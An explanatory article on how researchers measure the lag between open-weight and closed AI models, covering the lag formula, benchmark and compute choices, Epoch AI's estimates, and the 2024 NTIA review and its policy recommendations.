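# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what US release and export policy has made of the estimates

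## What the lag is and how it is calculated

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface. The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have tended to match them some months later. Since 2024, researchers and governments have tried to estimate this delay, called the lag. Their estimates range from about two months to well over a year. US officials have used such estimates in deciding whether to restrict the publication of weights and what American companies may export.

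### Why governments care about published weights

Weights are numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code has the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what is needed besides the weights: the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. It defines a closed model as a system whose procedure between input and output is hidden and may include several models and extra processing steps. This complicates comparisons between the two, because a test of a closed model covers everything its developer put behind the interface, while a test of an open-weight model covers the weights and whatever software the tester supplied.

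"Open-weight" and "open source" have different meanings, although people often use them interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private, and that Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models. The lag calculation classes models only by whether their weights are published.

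Publishing a model's weights is permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop some casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. On release, the developer of an open-weight model also gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model, all of which the developer of a closed model can do. Users can also retrain the weights to remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

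A rule against publishing a dangerous capability is most useful before the first open-weight model has that capability. Closed models usually have it first, which gives officials advance notice, and the lag measures how much notice they get (the NTIA called it the "policymaking runway"). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, describes the same interval as preparation time for people who defend computer networks, who can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar.

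### The formula

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test. Let T be the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

The score gap is a different quantity. If C is the best score of any closed model available on date D, and the new model is the best open-weight one, then

score gap = C − S

Here is an invented history of six models, each released on the first of the month.

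| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | Closed A | 40 |
| July, year 1 | Closed B | 45 |
| January, year 2 | Open X | 40 |
| June, year 2 | Closed C | 55 |
| October, year 2 | Closed D | 75 |
| December, year 2 | Open Y | 55 |

Open X scores 40 when it is released, a score that a closed model reached 12 months earlier, so the lag is 12 months. The best closed model that day, B, scores 45, so the score gap is 5 points. Eleven months later, Open Y scores 55, matching closed model C, which is 6 months old, so the lag has halved. But by then closed model D has reached 75, so the score gap has grown from 5 points to 20.

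When an open-weight model exactly matches an earlier closed one, as in these examples, the score gap equals the lag multiplied by the average rate at which the closed frontier, the best closed score so far, has risen since T. The frontier gained 5 points in the 12 months before Open X and 20 points in the 6 months before Open Y. Open-weight developers can therefore shorten the lag and still fall further behind in points if the closed frontier is rising faster.

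Real data show the same split. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page, applies the formula above to the composite index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It puts GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 51 points in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 60, 9 points higher. Both figures are correct, so a speaker can quote the 3.4 months to reassure an audience about open-weight models' progress or the 9 points to stress how far ahead the closed companies are.

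Months are more useful than index points for judging how much time a government has, and they allow comparison between tests with different scales. A point on one index has no fixed relation to a point on another. Even on the same index, the size of a point may change, since a revision can change the scores of models already listed.

### The choices behind an estimate

The formula leaves several choices open, starting with the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule on which different models can be compared. Some estimates use a single benchmark, and others use an index that combines many, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. This choice can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work, gives a lag of 4 months on the ECI in May 2026, about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly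 in September, and 6 to 7 months on cyber capabilities in October. The estimates also have different dates, so the choice of benchmark may not explain all of the variation.

Developers can also train a model for a particular test. A model trained on the test's questions will score higher than its ability warrants, and training on very similar tasks can have the same effect. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their makers don't publish the questions. If open-weight developers train for public tests more than closed developers do, a lag measured on those tests will be too short.

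Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. A closed model well ahead of its open rivals can then look level with them. To deal with this, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, from school mathematics problems in the first to long software tasks in the third. As a result, points are not equivalent across eras. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead applies one current index to every model back to 2023. That keeps the scale constant, but the tests are so hard for early models that their scores bunch together at the bottom and their ranking is noisy. The page leaves out one model, Solar Mini, because the index ranks it above open-weight models that were plainly stronger when it came out.

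Another way to estimate the lag is to compare training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of test results. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and it can mislead badly here. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at about 5.8 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute, yet the two models are less than two points apart on the ECI. Better methods explain some such differences. Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer acquire part of a stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the reasons that no closed lab's advance stays exclusive for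 long.

The next step is to decide when one model has caught up with another. Scores carry error, so a one-point difference may mean nothing. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, caught up with GPT-4, with 126. A stricter rule gives a longer lag. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

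The May 2026 calculation also differs from the simple formula in the date it counts from. The formula counts from the first day a closed model reached the open-weight model's score, while the May 2026 calculation counts from the last day the leading closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. In the invented history, closed models reached 40 in January of year 1 but did not pass it until July. Open X is therefore 12 months behind by the formula and 6 months behind by the May 2026 rule, assuming B's five-point lead is significant. Both rules are reasonable. The formula measures how long ago closed models first reached the capability, and the May 2026 rule measures how long ago they moved beyond it. The results differ most when the best closed models have gone a while without improving.

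How an estimate treats the time between open-weight releases makes a larger difference. The formula gives a lag only for the day an open-weight model comes out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses it this way, and only for the 23 models, of the 324 it tracks, that beat every earlier open-weight model. Between such releases, the best open-weight model gets older while the closed frontier may move on. In the invented history, the lag is 12 months when Open X comes out. Because no better open-weight model appears, it then grows by a day every day, reaching 23 months just before Open Y comes out. The lag averages 17.5 months over that period, but 9 months if only the two release days are counted.

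Release-day figures make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are, because they measure the lag only when it has just dropped. They are still right for some purposes, such as judging how quickly a particular company can reproduce a closed model's results. A daily average is better for estimating the typical lag, and Epoch AI used one in May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate instead took each score level that both kinds of model had reached and averaged the time open-weight models took to catch up. This includes delays that the release-day method misses. For example, a closed model reached 45 in July of year 1, and no open-weight model did so until Open Y, 17 months later. Open Y scored 55, so its release-day lag of 6 months was measured at that level and doesn't reflect the longer delay at 45.

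The last choice is which dates to compare. Nearly every estimate uses public release, because outsiders can see it, but companies have their models before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who also assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. Counting from the end of training would add those days to the lag, minus any time the open-weight developer held back its own model. A model can also be announced before it is released. Epoch AI's data give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, a gap of nearly four months, which is as long as some estimates of the entire lag. A closed model that is never released has no release date, so these calculations leave it out and may understate the true frontier.

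The right date depends on who is using the estimate. A government that tests closed models before release learns of a capability early, so it has more time to prepare before open models match it than the public dates imply. A network defender who must wait for general access doesn't get that extra time.

Every version of the calculation gives the delay only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. In the invented history, nobody can yet say what the lag will be for Closed D's 75, which is the number a government worried about Closed D would want. In 2026, AISI found in its cyber results that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, but cautioned that this did not predict whether later ones would repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

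### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Many estimates that readers think compare open-weight models with closed ones actually compare Chinese models with American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reported in 2026 that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind "the frontier". The accompanying chart plots the most capable US models against the most capable Chinese ones. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has a similar chart.

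Comparing open-weight with closed models currently gives similar results to comparing Chinese with American models, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. The overlap is incomplete, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The overlap is also recent. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were American, so the lag between open-weight and closed models had briefly closed without China catching up.

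## The US government's 2024 review of open-weight models

In early 2024, the US government began asking how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. One section of it gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about powerful models with published weights and report to the president on their risks and benefits, with policy recommendations. The NTIA, the Commerce agency that advises presidents on telecommunications and internet policy, did the work.

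The review covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws to attack. The definition excluded smaller models, however capable.

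The NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public 30 days to reply. In question 1.b it asked whether anyone could "generally estimate" the time between the deployment of a closed model and that of an open one with similar performance "on relevant tasks". It also asked how that time would change, which variables it depended on, and how those variables would develop in the coming months and years. Commenters had to decide for themselves which tasks were relevant and how similar the performance had to be, so their answers were unlikely to be comparable.

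### What the commenters answered

The NTIA received 332 comments and quoted a few answers about the lag in an endnote to its July 2024 report. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, compared the benchmark scores of the leading open-weight models and the best closed ones, and put the lag at around 1.5 years. Unlearn.AI, which makes AI tools for clinical trials, used people's ratings of model performance and estimated that open models take six months to a year to match OpenAI's. It expected longer delays in specialised fields, where developers need expert knowledge or data that is hard to get. Databricks, a data company that publishes its own models, gave no figure but thought that open developers were close behind and the gap might be closing.

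By the count of Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, an open model, GPT-J, took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2. Llama 2 70B then took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5, and Falcon-180B about ten months to exceed it. Hugging Face (2024), whose site hosts much of the world's downloadable AI, pointed out in its own comment that OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages. The full model was public by November 2019, nine months after OpenAI announced it. The 28 months may be a fair measure of how long outsiders took to build an equivalent model, but counting to the release of GPT-2's own weights reduces the first lag to nine months and removes most of the improvement.

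The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, also used GPT-3.5. It counted from that model's release in March 2022 to the release of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and inferred a lag of approximately two years, which it called a naive reading. The actual interval is 21 months, 13 months longer than Stability AI's figure for Llama 2. Stability AI's numbers are consistent with counting from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The table gives the interval for each combination of dates.

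| Open-weight model | Months from March 2022 | Months from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 16 | 8 |
| Falcon-180B (September 2023) | 18 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | 21 | 13 |

Eight of the 13 months come from the choice of start date and five from the choice of open-weight model. March 2022 is the right start date only if the earliest version of GPT-3.5 was already as good as the open-weight model. The right end date depends on whether Llama 2 had caught up or only come close. Neither comment contains the scores that would settle this.

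MIRI suggested that weights comparable to the closed models of March 2024 might be public by early 2026. It took only about four months, until the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not yet been released when MIRI wrote.

Other commenters doubted that a general figure was possible. Meta told the NTIA that there were too many variables, including developers' business models and whether people download Llama 2 from Meta or use it through a cloud service. The second of these has little to do with when an equally good model first appears. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, thought the delay was hard to predict because the main obstacle was funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw on a whim. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended asking developers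 about their models' performance and release plans, but warned that they might not answer.

Hugging Face wrote that how soon an open equivalent of a closed model appeared would vary with the model's usefulness and cost. It thought that more efficient algorithms and a focus on research favoured open developers, while money, concentrated data and a willingness to use legally untested methods favoured closed ones. It also expected responsible open projects to take longer, because they deal with legal and ethical problems before release. Hugging Face was much surer that open equivalents would appear than of when. It wrote that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one, and gave the example of GPT-3, which was followed by BLOOM and Meta's OPT in 2022.

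These doubts weaken forecasts more than measurements. Researchers can measure how long open-weight developers took to match GPT-3.5, although the answer depends on the definitions. To forecast the next delay, they have to guess whether Meta or another rich company will keep giving away models that are very expensive to train. CSET's advice makes sense because the company decides when to release a model.

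The commenters' estimates also lined up with the policies they wanted. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and MIRI, which gave the longest estimates of the current gap, both favoured limits on publication. CAIP's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends better forecasting of highly capable AI and preventing the wide release of high-risk weights. Databricks and Stability AI, which publish weights, described a gap that was small or shrinking. This could have happened without anyone choosing a number to suit an argument. But the commenters had no common method, and the NTIA had no easy way to tell whose estimate was best.

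### The CNAS forecast of a longer lag

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected open-weight developers to find it harder to keep up with closed ones.

The main reason was the cost of training. Spending on training had done more than anything else to improve the best models, and on current trends a single model would cost over $1 billion to train within a few years. Fewer companies could afford that, especially if publishing the weights meant giving up revenue. Withers cited Mistral, a French company that had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but kept its new one, Mistral Large, behind an online service. Mistral's chief executive asked the public for patience, explaining that the company could do only so much with 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

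AI companies were also becoming more secretive. Google had published the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, in 2017. OpenAI and Google later published methods for training models to follow instructions and for choosing a model's size to suit the available computing power. GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of its predecessors, so a competitor with enough chips knew roughly how to build one. Companies disclosed far less about how they built GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3.

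The same was happening with data. Withers wrote that, until at least 2022, developers could find enough good text in public sources and were limited mainly by computing power. As models grew, good text became scarce, and leading companies turned to specialised, private or machine-generated data, which costs money to buy or make. These companies had also begun selling cheaper and faster versions of their best models. That threatened one of the usual reasons for choosing an open-weight model, although it affects demand for these models more directly than their capability.

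The lag did not grow as Withers expected, though the argument was reasonable. Even the longer of Epoch AI's two averages for early 2026 is well below the year and a half that the Center for AI Policy reported in 2024. The methods differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the figures don't show a longer lag. One possible reason is that keeping methods and data secret doesn't prevent distillation. Competitors can also learn from each other's published work, and Withers noted that leading Chinese labs had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

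### What the NTIA adopted

The NTIA endorsed none of the commenters' estimates. In the body of its report, it wrote only that open models would probably show behaviour and performance similar to those of leading closed models "within months or years". That phrase is consistent with all of the estimates, but also with a lag of three months or five years. The estimates themselves are in the endnote to the phrase, and the 18-month figure there is the Center for AI Policy's, so citing it as the NTIA's is a misattribution.

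The NTIA also could not have relied on Epoch AI's estimate of a lag of about one year, which came out in November 2024, four months after the NTIA's report. The agency treated the length of the lag as unknown and recommended that the government measure it.

### How the policymaking runway was meant to work

The NTIA wanted the measurement for a procedure that officials would use to decide when to consider restricting weights. The procedure begins with tests of closed models, particularly those more capable than the best open-weight ones. Their capabilities are an early sign of what open-weight models will be able to do later. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was already planning to test leading models before and after release.

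For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each and list the possible responses. In an appendix, the NTIA gave the example of models that make it easier to build a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person would need to build the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. If only people with doctorates could build it and the materials are heavily regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 combinations. The NTIA used the grid to illustrate the method and did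 not propose it as policy.

The runway adds a measure of time, which the grid lacks. It is the period after a closed model crosses a threshold during which a restriction can still be fully effective. Officials would compare closed and open-weight models on complex tasks over time and watch for an open-weight model that is about to catch up.

The lag has to be long enough for the government to test the closed model, decide what to do and put a rule into effect. Nine months passed between Biden's order and the NTIA's report, which made recommendations but changed no rules. If a closed model had been released on the day of the order and the lag had been eight months, as Stability AI had found for Llama 2, an open-weight model would have matched it before the report came out. With the Center for AI Policy's figure of 18 months, the government would have had nine months left after the report.

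The procedure also depends on dangerous capabilities appearing in closed models first, and they may not. MIRI pointed out that new prompting methods, further training and supporting software can improve a finished model in ways that are hard to predict. Publishing the weights lets many more people look for such improvements. Withers gave hacking as an example. Models were still weak at sophisticated attacks, partly because little of the relevant training data was public, but a government with its own collection of software exploits could train an open-weight model on them. Tests of closed models might not reveal what the resulting model could do.

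Biological models raised a different problem, because if the best model of its kind is open from the start, there is no time to prepare for its risks before the weights are public. The NTIA described Evo, an open-weight model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, as a state-of-the-art design tool. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

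A restriction must also define the models it covers. The order's definition, based partly on the number of parameters, was already going out of date. Llama 2 70B met the definition, but Llama 3 8B, which beat it on several benchmarks, was too small. The NTIA advised officials to consider other factors, such as training compute, the data, the number of users and the results of capability tests.

A US rule would gain time only if it applied to the developers who were about to publish models. That was easier to assume in 2024 than it is today, because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. In 2024 the NTIA wrote that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad. Much of its concern was that rival countries would use them, and Withers had warned that Chinese labs could download models that US chip controls might stop them from training. But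 the NTIA recognised that if other countries could build such models and did not restrict them, the risks would remain whatever the United States did.

### Why the NTIA recommended monitoring

The NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights for now but should keep the option of doing so for some future models.

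Its stated reason was a lack of evidence about marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. In a speech in March 2024, before the agency had analysed the comments, an NTIA official said it had already learned the importance of marginal risk. The report also required that the risk go beyond what people can already do with published models, since a new rule cannot recall those.

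Little of the evidence met the test. The NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because attackers could already get free hacking tools. Good evidence did show that safeguards were easy to remove. Researchers had stripped the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200, but removing a model's refusals makes it dangerous only if it already has dangerous abilities.

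The clearest harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. People were already making it with open-weight image models, but these had far fewer than ten billion parameters and fell outside the order's definition. The lag in frontier capabilities was also irrelevant to this harm, because the models used to make the imagery were already public.

The length of the lag had little to do with the July 2024 decision not to restrict weights. The NTIA's findings on weapons and cyberattacks would have been the same if it had known that the lag was exactly six months, or exactly three years. So would its argument that a ban would make evidence harder to collect by limiting what researchers could learn about the technology.

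The case for waiting depends much more on the lag. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives in time to use it, and the NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk might come only after someone had released a model that posed it. If that model is closed, the lag is the time the government has to respond before an open-weight model matches it. In three years the government could investigate and then legislate, but with only three months it would need the tests, thresholds and legal powers ready in advance. The NTIA wrote that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks. Its recommendation therefore relied on having enough time, which a lag of "months or years" might or might not provide.

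MIRI accepted much of the same evidence but drew a different conclusion. It agreed that current systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks, but wanted to set a precedent for later ones that developers should publish weights only if they could be confident that no significant harm would follow. The NTIA, by contrast, wanted evidence of danger before restricting a model. Knowing the exact lag would not settle that disagreement, although a short lag strengthens MIRI's case because it leaves less time to correct a mistake.

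President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, about six months after the NTIA's report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, includes some tasks similar to those in the earlier order. But its cybersecurity provisions rely on voluntary oversight of advanced models and do not require government clearance before release.

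## November 2024: the estimate of about one year

Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* in November 2024, after the NTIA had recommended in July that the government measure the lag. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told Time that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. His team had analysed hundreds of notable models going back to 2018, comparing training compute and scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

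The estimate was about one year, but open models trailed closed ones by anywhere from about half a year to more than a year and a half, depending on the test.

### Where Epoch AI draws the line

Epoch AI sorts models by how outsiders can access them. Anyone can download the weights of some models, such as Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and use them without restriction. The licenses of other downloadable models set conditions on use, as with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or forbid commercial use, as with Mistral Large 2. Closed models include those that outside programmers can build on through an API, such as GPT-4, and those that people can use only in a hosted product, such as Grok-2 Beta.

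The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the software industry's standard for open source, had just published a definition that requires developers to share their code and detailed information about their training data, as well as downloadable weights. Applying that definition would have excluded Llama, the most important open model of 2024. Meta rejected the definition.

Meta's licence also prohibited military use. But shortly before Epoch AI published its report, Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model. Licence terms do little to stop someone who already has the weights, so a government worried about misuse has good reason to count models with restrictive licences as open.

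### Six months on one test, twenty on another

When Epoch AI summarised the report in February 2025, it gave a lag of 6 months on GPQA Diamond and 20 months on MMLU. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by specialists. MMLU is an older and easier collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In an August 2025 analysis of models small enough for a home computer, which the website Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch AI gave the report a slightly wider range of 5 to 22 months.

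The midpoints of the two ranges are 13 and 13.5 months, so "about one year" fairly describes the middle of either. But a 12-month estimate would be off by 6 months for GPQA Diamond and 8 months for MMLU.

Readers can use the GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI released with its February summary to see how open and closed models are paired. The table applies the simple lag formula to four open-weight models.

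| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 38% | GPT-4 Turbo, 43% (November 2023) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 42% | GPT-4 Turbo, 43% (November 2023) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (June 2024) | 43% | GPT-4 Turbo, 43% (November 2023) | 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 51% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% (June 2024) | 1 month |

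The lags in the top three rows are close to the reported 6 months, but they are all measured from the release of GPT-4 Turbo, so they provide less evidence than three independent estimates would. The one-month lag for Llama 3.1 405B is sensitive to small errors in the scores. Claude 3 Opus had scored 48% in March 2024, and most scores in the data have a standard deviation of two to four points. If Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus were really level, the lag would be more than four months.

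GPQA Diamond is also of little use for earlier years. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. Llama 2 70B scored 25% and Mixtral 8x7B 29%. Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 33%. The test could hardly separate the open models of 2023 from one another, let alone show how long they had taken to reach a given level.

MMLU is easy enough to distinguish between weaker models, which may partly explain why it gives a longer lag. Open developers may also have become faster by 2024, when most of the useful GPQA Diamond scores begin. A single average for the whole period can't separate these explanations. If the difference comes from the tests, a government should choose the one closest to the capability it worries about, but if open developers had sped up, the 20-month figure was already out of date.

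### The lag in training compute

Epoch AI's second measure was how long open developers took to train a model with as much compute as an earlier closed one. For many models, Epoch AI estimates compute as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Meta itself reported.

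Estimates for closed models are much rougher. OpenAI did not disclose these numbers for GPT-4, so Epoch AI used what was known about the hardware and the length of training to estimate 2.1 × 10²⁵, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. For Mistral Large, it started from a press report that training had cost less than €20 million, then assumed that a chip cost €1.90 an hour to rent and ran at 30% of its maximum speed.

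On the central estimates, Llama 3.1 405B used almost twice as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 16 months later. But if GPT-4's compute was at the low end of the interval, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, had already passed it in June 2024, after 15 months. If it was at the high end, even Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than GPT-4, and the lag was still growing. On either assumption, Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

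The lag can differ depending on whether it is measured by compute or by test scores, because developers learn to get better results from the same amount of compute. The figures below, also from Epoch AI, use the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because Epoch did not list a GPQA Diamond score for the original.

| Model | Weights | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
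| Llama 3 70B | Open | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Open | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 by nine points with about a twentieth of the compute. Judged by compute alone, open developers would have seemed well short of GPT-4 in May 2024. Models trained with very different amounts of compute also scored similarly on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 43% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 45%, although Meta had used about 13 times as much compute.

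Distillation makes training compute even harder to count. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Epoch AI notes that Flash's total implicitly includes the compute behind Pro. Likewise, when an open developer distils a competitor's closed model, counting only the open developer's own compute leaves out the competitor's, which is much of the compute behind the result.

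One advantage of compute over test scores is that a developer can't raise it by training on the test questions. It is a reasonable measure of whether open developers can afford the largest training runs, and many still can't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a government that wants to know when a downloadable model will have a given capability should give more weight to the scores, because a model can acquire the capability long before its developer matches a competitor's spending.

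### Sixteen months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B

The best-known comparison in the report is between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to Time, Meta's model took about 16 months to match the capabilities of the first GPT-4. Results on WeirdML, a separate test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, broadly agree. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing? Evidence from WeirdML* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4's performance on that test.

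The delay is somewhat shorter on GPQA Diamond. Mixtral 8x22B, released on 17 April 2024, matched the 33% scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Llama 3 70B, released a day later, scored 38%. That was 13 months after GPT-4's original release. Llama 3 70B's five-point lead could be noise, but DeepSeek-V2's nine-point lead in May is less likely to be. Open-weight models had probably passed GPT-4 on this test before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

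The 16 months is also how long people waited for a downloadable model at least as good as GPT-4, which can be much longer than the new model's own lag at release. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 405B scored 18 points higher than GPT-4, and its lag at release was far shorter than 16 months.

The time open models took to match GPT-4 is the relevant measure of how long policymakers have to prepare. But it is a poor basis for predicting the next lag, because GPT-4 was an unusual model. Epoch AI later built a combined index, the ECI, and found that GPT-4 had held first place on it for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

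OpenAI's closed competitors also needed about 12 of those 16 months to surpass GPT-4, and Meta needed roughly four months more. Most of the delay therefore reflects OpenAI's lead over all other developers, including well-funded closed ones. The part related to openness is probably much shorter than 16 months, and a forecast based on the full figure assumes that the next leading closed model will be as far ahead of its closed rivals as GPT-4 was.

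### Waiting for Llama 4

Epoch AI's estimate described the past, and there was already reason to expect a shorter lag. Meta was working on Llama 4, which it was widely expected to release openly, and Time reported that doing so could shrink the gap further. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in July 2024 that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. He also wrote that Meta could afford to give them away because, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not make its money by selling access to models.

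This made the forecast depend heavily on Meta, which had to train a model that could compete with the best closed ones and still want to publish it. EleutherAI had warned the NTIA about this kind of dependence on a few rich backers.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with downloadable weights in April 2025. It previewed a larger one, Behemoth, but did not release it with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already narrowed the gap in January by publishing R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. Cottier's team had been right that the lag might shorten, though most people had been watching a developer other than DeepSeek.

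Jean-Stanislas Denain's *Models with downloadable weights currently lag behind the top-performing models*, which Epoch AI last updated on 7 February 2025, compares o1 with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that was the best downloadable one at the time of the comparison. Epoch AI found o1 ahead by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest MATH problems. On the same page, Epoch AI added that R1 was only 2 points behind o3-mini, the new leader, on those MATH problems, and concluded that the gap had shrunk significantly.

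These gaps are in scores, so they can't be compared directly with a one-year lag. The fall from 29 points to 2 also exaggerates the change somewhat, because scores were nearing the test's maximum. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 81% in September 2024, so no later model could beat it by more than 19 points. GPQA Diamond would have been a better check, but the update doesn't compare R1 and o3-mini on it. Still, a 2-point gap is hard to reconcile with open models being a year behind in mathematics, since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had come out only four months before R1.

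The February page nevertheless repeats the older range of 6 to 20 months. Both statements are accurate, because the range covers a period when open developers were often slow, while R1 showed what they could do in early 2025. A reader who took the range as the current lag would have been misled. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months.

### What a year was supposed to allow

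Like the NTIA, Epoch AI saw the lag as time to prepare. In the passage that Time quotes from the report, Epoch AI calls it a window for AI companies as well as policymakers. The US government had begun to use that window by August 2024, when its AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to collaborate on safety research and testing.

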